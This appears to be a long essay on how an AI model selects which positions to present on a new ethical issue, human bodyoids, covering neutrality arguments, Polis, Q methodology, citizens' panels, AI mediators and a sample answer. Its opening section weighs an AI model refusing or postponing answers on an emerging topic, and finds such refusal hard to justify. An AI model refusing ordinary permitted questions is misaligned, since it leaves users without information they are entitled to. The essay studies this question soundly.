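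When the opinion piece on bodyoids had just appeared, there was no public debate to withdraw from and no obvious stronger side. But anyone who asked about bodyoids had most likely heard of them from the piece or reports of it. If the assistant refused to answer, those users would be left with the proposers' account. Refusal could also hurt the proposers by making the subject sound shameful. So refusing would probably have some effect, though its direction is harder to predict than in the case of Tiananmen Square.

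A model that refuses because it doesn't know what people think is neutral in aim, so "agenda" is an odd word for its refusal. OpenAI's objection makes more sense as a point about effects. But if an unintended effect is enough to make a refusal an agenda, the same is true of almost any list of positions. The objection is a good reason to prefer a careful answer to silence, but not to require that the answer have no slant.

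Postponing the list is easier to defend than refusing to discuss the subject. An assistant could explain what a bodyoid is, say that nobody has yet published a reply to the proposal, and ask what the user wants to decide. This is reasonable if better information is likely to appear soon and the user loses little by waiting. A curious reader in the spring of 2025 was in that situation, since critics published their arguments later that year.

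A member of a hospital committee that meets next week can't wait for sides to form. In the meantime, a company looking for investors or an editor who needs a headline will describe the issue, and those descriptions will face less competition if assistants hold back. The assistant also can't know whether the user will come back. Waiting can therefore justify leaving the positions out of a first reply, but it is a poor excuse once the user has asked for them.

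### Discovering positions that already exist

A defender of neutrality could say that the assistant discovers positions rather than creating them, because they exist as logical possibilities before anyone holds them. A chemist who works out which compounds a set of atoms could form is not taking sides between the compounds. If two chemists produce different lists, at least one has made a mistake, but neither has shown favouritism.

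This reply is right about each position taken separately. An assistant that lists research "only after two independent checks" as a position hasn't made up that possibility. The reply also gives critics a firmer basis for showing that the assistant missed a position, even if nobody holds it.

There are too many positions to list. Someone could allow research on a bodyoid for any number of days, and each limit is a different position. A chemist with room for four compounds out of thousands would also have to decide which ones to include. The assistant may list only positions it has discovered, but it still has to choose among them, except on the rare question that has only a few possible answers.

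### A fair rule with unequal results

A referee who applies the offside rule to both teams is neutral even if the rule suits the faster team. Courts and elections work in much the same way, and people who lose often still accept the result as fair. By this standard, an assistant is neutral if it follows a fair rule for choosing positions, whatever happens to each position afterwards.

This is the best of the replies, and it refutes the claim that no kind of neutrality is possible. The five-step argument shows that a rule will have unequal effects, but a procedure can be neutral without having equal effects. Even tossing a coin to choose between protection and profit would be a neutral procedure, though each reader would get a one-sided answer.

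Several rules may be fair and still favour different people. If someone chooses among them after working out who would gain, the rule only hides the favouritism. Adopting a rule before the issue appears, and using it for every issue, is safer. A company that wrote its rule in 2024 could not have been trying to help the people who would propose bodyoids in 2025.

Even a rule adopted in advance can predictably favour one side. The rule "Describe the views in reliable publications" names no position, but across new issues it will favour whoever publishes first, often the people who want to do the new thing. The company can foresee this without knowing what the next issue will be. If it keeps the rule, it should have a reason that people whose views it disadvantages could accept, such as protecting users from invented claims.

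### Influence that nobody can predict

An influence nobody can predict may also seem to favour nobody. Suppose the choice of question will move five supporters between two positions, with a 50% chance of each direction. Each position's expected gain is 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 5 = 0. Neither position's supporters have grounds to complain beforehand, just as neither team can complain about a coin toss. The experiment with ten parallel worlds suggests that some alignments are this hard to predict.

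But not knowing the odds is different from knowing that they are even. If the true chance were 60% for one position, its expected gain would be 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5, or one supporter, even if nobody knew it. Companies can also learn more about the odds. A company that could test two answers on a few hundred people but chooses not to has a weaker excuse than one that tested them and found no pattern.

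Some tilts are already fairly predictable, such as the pull of the middle option and the advantage of publishing first. Even a fair coin toss favours one position, and if every assistant followed the same toss, that position would gain everywhere. The reply works as a defence of the assistant's aim when nobody could have foreseen the tilt, but it does little to show that the effect is neutral.

### Effects too small to matter

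Every description has some effect, so a standard that forbids any effect would rule out every newspaper and textbook. A more sensible standard would ignore small effects, and most of the effects that researchers have measured from ordinary descriptions are small.

Omitting a position is also less worrying when the issue is new. The Center for Human-Compatible AI bases its idea of fairness on the equal dignity of the people who hold opinions, without assuming that the opinions are equally good, so leaving out a position that nobody holds yet doesn't insult anyone. But Fisher and colleagues also value neutrality because it lets people make their own decisions. That reason is just as strong on a new issue, because a reader who never hears of a position may find it harder to choose.

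Whether an effect is small also depends on whether one looks at the share of readers affected or the number. If two million people read an answer and it changes the opinion of 0.5% of them, 10,000 people have changed their minds. That would rarely decide a national vote, but it could matter more when an issue is new, because the first few people to speak in public affect who joins them. A company can therefore reasonably ignore small effects for most answers, but it should be slower to do so when its assistant is one of the first places people learn about an issue.

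### What survives of the strong thesis

An assistant can be neutral in some ways when choosing which positions to present. It can avoid trying to help any position, and it can follow a rule that ignores who gains. But when a new issue has many possible positions, no short list of them has equal effects by every reasonable measure, and often nothing outside the answer settles which measure to use.

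An answer can still be bad if the narrower claim is true. If an answer describes only the 15 and the 35, a critic can point to one that describes all four groups, which does better whether people are thinking about protection or about profit. That complaint is much harder to make about an answer organised around protection if the only alternative is one organised around profit.

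## Ways to build the set of positions that leave less to the assistant

An assistant has less to make up if somebody has already asked people what they think. Several methods collect opinions without starting from a list of sides. The organisers still make choices, but participants can add views the organisers missed, and critics can usually see what the organisers did.

### How Polis finds groups

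Polis is open-source software that lets large numbers of people vote on short statements about a topic. An organiser describes the topic and writes some *seed statements* so the first participants have something to vote on. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can also write their own statements for later participants to vote on.

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain in *Polis* how the software turns these votes into groups. It makes a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, and records +1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Most people see only some of the statements, so it fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It drops anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements.

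The next step reduces the table to a flat map. *Principal component analysis* finds the combination of statements on which people differ most, then the unrelated combination on which they differ next most. These become the map's two axes, and people who voted alike appear close together. The University of Melbourne's *The Polis visualisation* points out that the axes don't represent any particular statement, so somebody has to study the votes and decide what each axis is about.

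Polis then groups the people on the map using *k-means clustering*. It places k centres on the map, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of the people assigned to it, and repeats the last two steps until nobody changes group. It tries two, three, four and five groups and keeps the number that separates people most cleanly.

Finally, the software looks for statements that mark each group. It estimates the chance that a member agrees with a statement as:

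(1 + number who agreed) / (2 + number who voted)

Suppose 40 of the 48 voters in one group agree with a statement, but only 9 of the 48 voters outside it do. The estimated probabilities of agreeing are 0.82 and 0.20, so members are about four times as likely to agree, and the statement describes the group well. Polis also multiplies the groups' estimates together to find common ground. This statement scores 0.16, while one with an estimate of 0.70 in both groups would score 0.49.

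In 2015, volunteers in Taiwan used Polis to ask people how the government should treat Uber. Nearly 2,000 people took part. After the organisers removed unclear or repeated statements and the software dropped people with few votes, 98 statements and 1,238 participants remained. Polis found two groups, one for Uber and one against it. The main axis accounted for 22% of the variation in votes, and the second accounted for 6.2%. The second axis seemed to reflect attitudes to regulation, which had little to do with whether someone liked Uber. The people most opposed to regulation tended to be strongly for or strongly against Uber, so a summary with only the two groups would have hidden their shared opposition to regulation.

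Many of the taxi and Uber drivers in that consultation already knew what they wanted. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) used Polis to ask a less familiar question about which rules an AI chatbot should follow. They recruited 1,002 Americans, who contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The software again found two groups.

But the researchers had excluded people who had never read or talked about generative AI, because pilot tests without this filter had produced poor data. In pilots without seed statements, participants were often confused and proposed rules unrelated to the task. In the spring of 2025, a similar filter would have excluded nearly everyone from a consultation on bodyoids. The organisers would have had to explain the idea first, and their explanation could have influenced the statements people wrote.

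### How Q methodology finds perspectives

Q methodology, which the psychologist William Stephenson introduced in 1935, needs far fewer people. Researchers collect what people have said about a topic and choose a few dozen statements to represent it. Each participant sorts the statements on a grid from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The grid has only a few places at each end, so participants have to decide what matters most to them.

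The researchers then compare people's whole rankings. In this invented example, three people each rank five statements about bodyoids from +2 to −2.

| Statement | One of the 30 | One of the 35 | One of the 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The body deserves protection for its own sake | +2 | −2 | −2 |
| Nobody should sell human bodies | +1 | +2 | −1 |
| A company might fail to check for a brain | 0 | +1 | 0 |
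| Patients need more organs | −1 | 0 | +2 |
| Bodyoids could spare laboratory animals | −2 | −1 | +1 |

The correlation between two people is the sum of the products of their scores for each statement, divided by 10. The first and third people have a correlation of −0.9, so their rankings are almost opposites. The second person has a correlation of 0 with the first and 0.1 with the third. A yes-or-no question would put the second person on the same side as one of the others, even though the second person's ranking resembles neither of theirs.

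Researchers then use *factor analysis* to look for a few typical rankings that could explain correlations like these among all the participants. Each typical ranking, or *factor*, stands for a shared perspective, which the researchers describe and name.

*A Q methodology study on divergent perspectives on CRISPR-Cas9 in the Netherlands* (2021) used this method on a gene-editing technique that was new to some of its 30 participants. The participants read a short text, watched a clip from a television programme for twelve-year-olds, and sorted 32 statements that the researchers had based on academic papers and popular media. The analysis produced seven factors, and the researchers kept five as perspectives, which together accounted for 63% of the variation. They gave these perspectives names such as "pragmatic optimism" and "concerned scepticism". Fourteen people fitted the first perspective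 and only two fitted "enthusiastic support".

The method can detect a perspective that only two participants hold, which a poll could easily miss, so it suits an issue on which nobody yet knows what people might think. But it can't show how common a perspective is. *Student and staff perceptions of alcohol as part of student life* explains that researchers choose participants for their diverse views, not to represent the population.

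When the CRISPR researchers asked whether any statements were missing, nobody suggested one. That is only weak evidence that the list was complete, since people in Schuman and Presser's experiment on jobs hardly ever went beyond the answers on the card. For bodyoids, researchers in the spring of 2025 would also have found little beyond the original article to draw statements from. They could have interviewed people first, which is one of the methods *Exploring subjective constructions of health in China* describes for gathering statements.

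### Choices that remain with the organisers

Both methods depend on who takes part. The Taiwanese organisers invited drivers' groups and advertised on Facebook to reach men and women from different regions. The CRISPR researchers went to a university, a village and a large city. Society Speaks' *The Download* (2026), a page on a site that works much like Polis, invited votes on five statements about a newsletter that covered brainless human clones, but it had no participants and needed at least seven for an analysis.

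Organisers also write the first statements, called seeds. In the 119 Polis conversations that Gelauff (2026) studied in *It Takes Three to Converse*, organisers prepared a median of 23 seeds per conversation. In Huang and colleagues' study, seven of the 21 seeds came from principles that Anthropic was already using for Claude. The researchers thought the seeds made little difference because participants eventually had 275 statements to vote on. That is plausible for the final list of rules, but seeds may also influence what participants think the topic is.

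The balance of statements can determine the groups even when nobody's opinion changes. Suppose the 100 invented people vote consistently on ten statements, seven about protecting bodyoids and three about profit. If k-means divides them into two groups, it separates the 45 who want protection from the other 55. With three statements about protection and seven about profit, it divides the same people 35 to 65. Polis can look for up to five groups, so it would find all four in votes this tidy, but real votes are much messier.

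Gelauff had the number of groups Polis reported for 114 conversations, and in 75% of them it was two. Polis can't report that everyone belongs to one group. It also starts each new calculation from the last one, so the result depends partly on the order in which votes arrived. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, the number changed in 42 of 112 conversations, usually upwards. He doesn't claim the new numbers are more accurate, but a finding of two groups in Polis isn't enough to show that the public has two views.

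*Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) raises the more basic concern that principal component analysis was not designed for votes with only two values. It also criticises Polis for filling in missing votes with averages and for fixing the number of groups from outside. The last criticism is slightly too strong, since the software chooses the number itself, though only from two to five.

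Polis also selects which statements people see. Under its usual formula, a statement supported by all of its first ten voters gets 121 times the weight of an otherwise similar statement rejected by all of its first ten, so an unpopular idea may rarely reach the people who would have agreed with it. A software error switched this weighting off from March 2025 to July 2026, so the weighting would not have affected a consultation on bodyoids in the spring of 2025.

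Q methodology has a similar problem with its factors. Before interpreting them, researchers usually *rotate* them, re-expressing the same results so that each person fits one factor more clearly. Akhtar-Danesh (2023), in *Impact of factor rotation on Q-methodology analysis*, tried this on 40 people's rankings of statements about legalising marijuana. With the same rankings and the same number of factors, the largest factor had 22 people without rotation, and 13, 10 or 20 with three standard kinds of rotation.

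These choices are a reason to publish the votes and analyse them in more than one way. The methods are still useful, because a participant in Polis can write "I don't think it's a person, but I don't want anyone selling it" even if no organiser has thought of that view.

### Panels and AI mediators

Citizens' panels give people more time to learn. A small group of residents hears from experts and discusses a question, often over several days. *Points to consider in the development of national human genome editing policy* reports that one of the greatest disagreements at an Australian citizens' jury on genome editing was about the status of the human embryo and how far research may use it. On a new issue, a panel could similarly find the question that divides people by noting what its members still disagree about once they understand the subject.

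The choice of participants may influence some of the answers. *Public perceptions and expectations* reports on workshops about organoids with 51 people in Italy, Greece and Denmark, including patients, tissue donors and members of religious organisations. Organisers who choose people by their roles have already guessed whose views will differ, even if everyone they choose has an obvious interest in the subject, as these participants do.

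A panel can also take its sides from an earlier stage. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a Taiwanese consultation on regulating AI in which 104 people voted on Polis, and the software reported five groups. The organisers used these groups and the most divisive statements to plan a 44-person workshop held three days after the vote. The groups averaged about 21 people, which is not many to base a public discussion on.

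Language models can now do some of the work of a human mediator. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports experiments in which 5,734 people in Britain discussed political and social questions with the help of a system called the Habermas Machine. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, participants wrote down their opinions, and the system drafted statements for the whole group. Participants then ranked the drafts, criticised them, read revised versions and chose a winner. They preferred the system's statements to ones written by human mediators.

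The first step would be useful for an emerging issue, because people give their opinions before they see any list. The later steps have a different purpose, because the researchers trained the system to maximise the group's approval. Its winning statement on bodyoids might be that nobody should use such a body without an independent check for a brain. Almost all of the 100 might accept that, but a reader would learn nothing from it about their disagreement over profit. Anyone looking for positions would need to keep the original opinions and criticisms too.

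*Generative social choice*, which Fish and colleagues proposed in 2023, produces a short list of statements meant to represent a whole population. A language model writes possible statements and predicts how much each participant would agree with them. An algorithm then chooses k statements so that, roughly, no group as large as 1/k of the population would all prefer some other statement to the ones meant to represent them. With 100 people and four statements, the guarantee covers groups of at least 25, which includes the groups of 30 and 35 but not those of 20 and 15. Seven statements would cover all four groups. The rule for choosing statements is clear, but somebody still has to decide how many to include.

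*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that researchers have done relatively little to test how well language models perform such tasks. Predicted opinions are especially worrying when an issue is new. In one prompt from *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), a model chooses a consensus statement after reading short profiles of 20 voters, with details such as occupation, political views and religion. A model that guessed opinions on bodyoids from such profiles would probably reproduce the divisions over abortion and business regulation. It is safer to have the model summarise what people have written.

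### When the answer has to come today

Most users will not wait for a panel. Broadcasters have a similar problem when a story breaks. The BBC used to think of fairness mainly as a balance between two sides. According to Petley, in *It isn't a beauty contest*, the 2007 report *From Seesaw to Wagon Wheel* said that impartiality means reflecting a wide range of opinion, not just balancing left and right. The wagon wheel is a diagram used in televised cricket, with lines spreading out from the batsman to show where his shots went, at any angle and to any distance.

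The image is a good reminder that positions need not come in opposite pairs or get equal space. It doesn't show which positions to include, and the report left that choice to editors. But one of the report's twelve principles was that the BBC should be open with its audience about how it tries to be impartial. An assistant can be open in the same way, and it can choose a form of answer that depends less on which positions it lists.

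One way is to give considerations before positions. People who disagree can share a consideration, so leaving one out is less likely to exclude a whole group than leaving out a position. The CRISPR study cites a survey of 1,013 Dutch people about genetic modification that found 43 reasons in favour, 45 against and 36 that were conditional. A table of pros and cons would have left out the conditional reasons, which were 29% of the total. But an answer with five considerations would have left out 119 of the 124, and readers who wanted to know where people stand would have had to infer it.

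Later research can turn considerations into positions by asking people to rate each consideration. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) grouped members of citizens' assemblies by the ratings they gave before any discussion. The researchers set the number of groups at five for every topic, so with this method, too, someone has to choose the number of positions.

Sorting people by two questions is more informative when the questions are independent, as the questions about protection and profit nearly are in the invented population. The hunting study by Tarvirdians and colleagues suggests that more questions reveal a wider range of views without clearly helping readers understand them. Readers can usually follow two questions but may struggle with a third.

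An assistant could instead vary its answer at random, so that some users read about protection first and others about profit. This would stop millions of people from getting the same slant. But the answers would be inconsistent, and two members of a hospital committee might arrive with different accounts and each suspect the other's assistant of bias. Nobody seems to have tested whether varying the answers reduces the effect on a whole population.

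Choosing the positions themselves at random is riskier. Suppose an assistant picks three of six positions for each user. Each position then appears in half the answers, but any two given positions appear together in only 20% of them, so most readers would miss at least one of two directly opposed views. It is better to give everyone the same list and vary only its order, as researchers often do in surveys. *Japanese attitudes toward human brain organoid research*, for example, showed people nine possible concerns in random order.

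An assistant can also say, in a single sentence, that it worked out the positions itself. This corrects the false impression, which "some people argue" can give, that people already hold them. It may not do much to reduce the assistant's influence, because people in the experiment on obscure political topics moved just as far towards the chatbot's view when they noticed its bias as when they didn't. Bolsen and Druckman found that warnings worked better than later corrections, so the sentence should come before the list. If it appears with every answer, though, readers will soon stop noticing it.

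Finally, the assistant could ask the user what matters to them. Someone deciding whether to invest in a company needs a different answer from someone on an ethics committee. An open question also avoids suggesting answers, but many people who have just heard of bodyoids won't know what matters to them yet. Huang and colleagues' pilots suggest that people need some examples before they can contribute. The assistant should therefore ask after a short explanation, and still give a useful answer if the user doesn't want to reply.

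### A sample answer

Here is an answer an assistant could have given in April 2025 to someone who asked for "the different views" on human bodyoids. The letters mark choices that someone could dispute.

> A bodyoid would be a living human body that scientists grow from stem cells and alter so that it never develops a brain (A). Three Stanford researchers proposed the idea and the name last month. Nobody can make one yet. I found no published replies to their article, so I worked out the views below myself, and I don't know how many people hold them. Bodyoids might provide organs for patients and replace some experiments on animals. People might worry about whether such a body deserves respect for its own sake, whether anyone could be sure it feels nothing, and who would own it (B). They could disagree about whether we owe the body protection and whether companies should be allowed to produce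 it for profit (C). Any combination of answers is possible. For example, someone might think the body needs no protection and still want to keep it out of the market (D). Others might want all work to wait until scientists can show that it feels nothing (E). People you usually agree with may see this differently. Are you facing a particular decision, or is one of these points most important to you (F)?

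| | Choice | A possible objection |
|---|---|---|
| A | Calling it "a living human body" | A supporter might say that a body with no brain is closer to a collection of organs |
| B | Five considerations, with the benefits first | The list omits the safety of patients, and its order may make the worries look secondary |
| C | Two questions | Someone may think that only the first is a moral question |
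| D | One combination as an example | It gives the 35 a sentence of their own and the other three groups none |
| E | Adding a delay | Other positions, such as permission for animal bodyoids only, are missing |
| F | Asking at the end | The reader has already seen the assistant's list and may choose from it |

The answer is a little under 200 words, about as much as many people will read. The assistant could vary the order of the considerations and the example in D between users without changing what the answer covers. It could also drop the example, but then the 35 might not notice that the answer allows for their views.

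### Updating the answer

This answer would have been out of date by October 2026, because Catholic World Report, Blaze Media and others had published their views. The assistant should replace its own versions of these views with what the writers said, name those writers, and drop the sentence about finding no replies.

Published critics may also raise points the assistant missed. Silicon Canals reports that Jose Cibelli, one of the first scientists to try to clone human embryos, said the idea of transferring people into cloned replacement bodies "sounds crazy" and asked how anyone could demonstrate its safety. He was discussing a narrower proposal than bodyoids in general, but his objection shows why patient safety belongs on the list.

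The assistant should be slower to remove views. If it finds no published defence of the view held by the 35, it can keep the view and say so, since a lack of published support doesn't show that nobody agrees. It also shouldn't give a view half the answer just because half the articles support it, since people who write articles differ from people who don't. A good survey that first lets people answer in their own words would be a better reason to change the proportions.

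Once a legislature is considering a bill or campaign groups have formed, the assistant can describe the actual dispute. It should still mention views missing from the dispute if they would help the user decide. For example, opponents of a bill may oppose it for different reasons, which a user who knows only the two sides of the vote would miss.

### Recognising echoes of earlier answers

Some of the new articles may repeat what an assistant told their writers, and those that do are not independent evidence. By the formula for correlated descriptions, 20 articles would provide about as much information as 1.1 independent ones if their average correlation were 0.9, a figure invented for illustration. The assistant should check where a view came from before counting how many articles repeat it. An article is better evidence if its writer gives reasons or experience that the assistant's answer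 did not contain, and worse evidence if it lists the same positions in the same order under the same names.

Dates can also help. Gelauff used them to work out whether organisers were rewriting participants' statements. Of the statements organisers added partway through, 9.8% were near-copies of something a participant had written earlier, but only 0.2% were near-copies of something written later. A company could similarly compare pages from before and after its assistant first described an issue. If a phrase appears only afterwards, it may have come from the assistant, although someone could also have thought of it independently. With bodyoids, the comparison would have been weak at first because there were so few earlier pages.

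Randomly varying an assistant's wording could make it easier to trace essays that copy its answers. The assistant could describe a position in two equally accurate ways and give each version to half its users. Essays that repeat either version almost word for word probably drew on its answers. The company would have to keep a record of both versions, and the method would miss writers who paraphrased. It seems feasible but is untested.

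Someone who learned a position from an assistant may still believe it. If a nurse reads about the 35, recognises her own view and writes an article, she is a real supporter, and later answers should include her. But her article doesn't show that people would have divided this way without the assistant's help. To find out whether they would have, researchers would have to ask people who have not yet read an assistant's answer, and let them reply in their own words before showing them any list.
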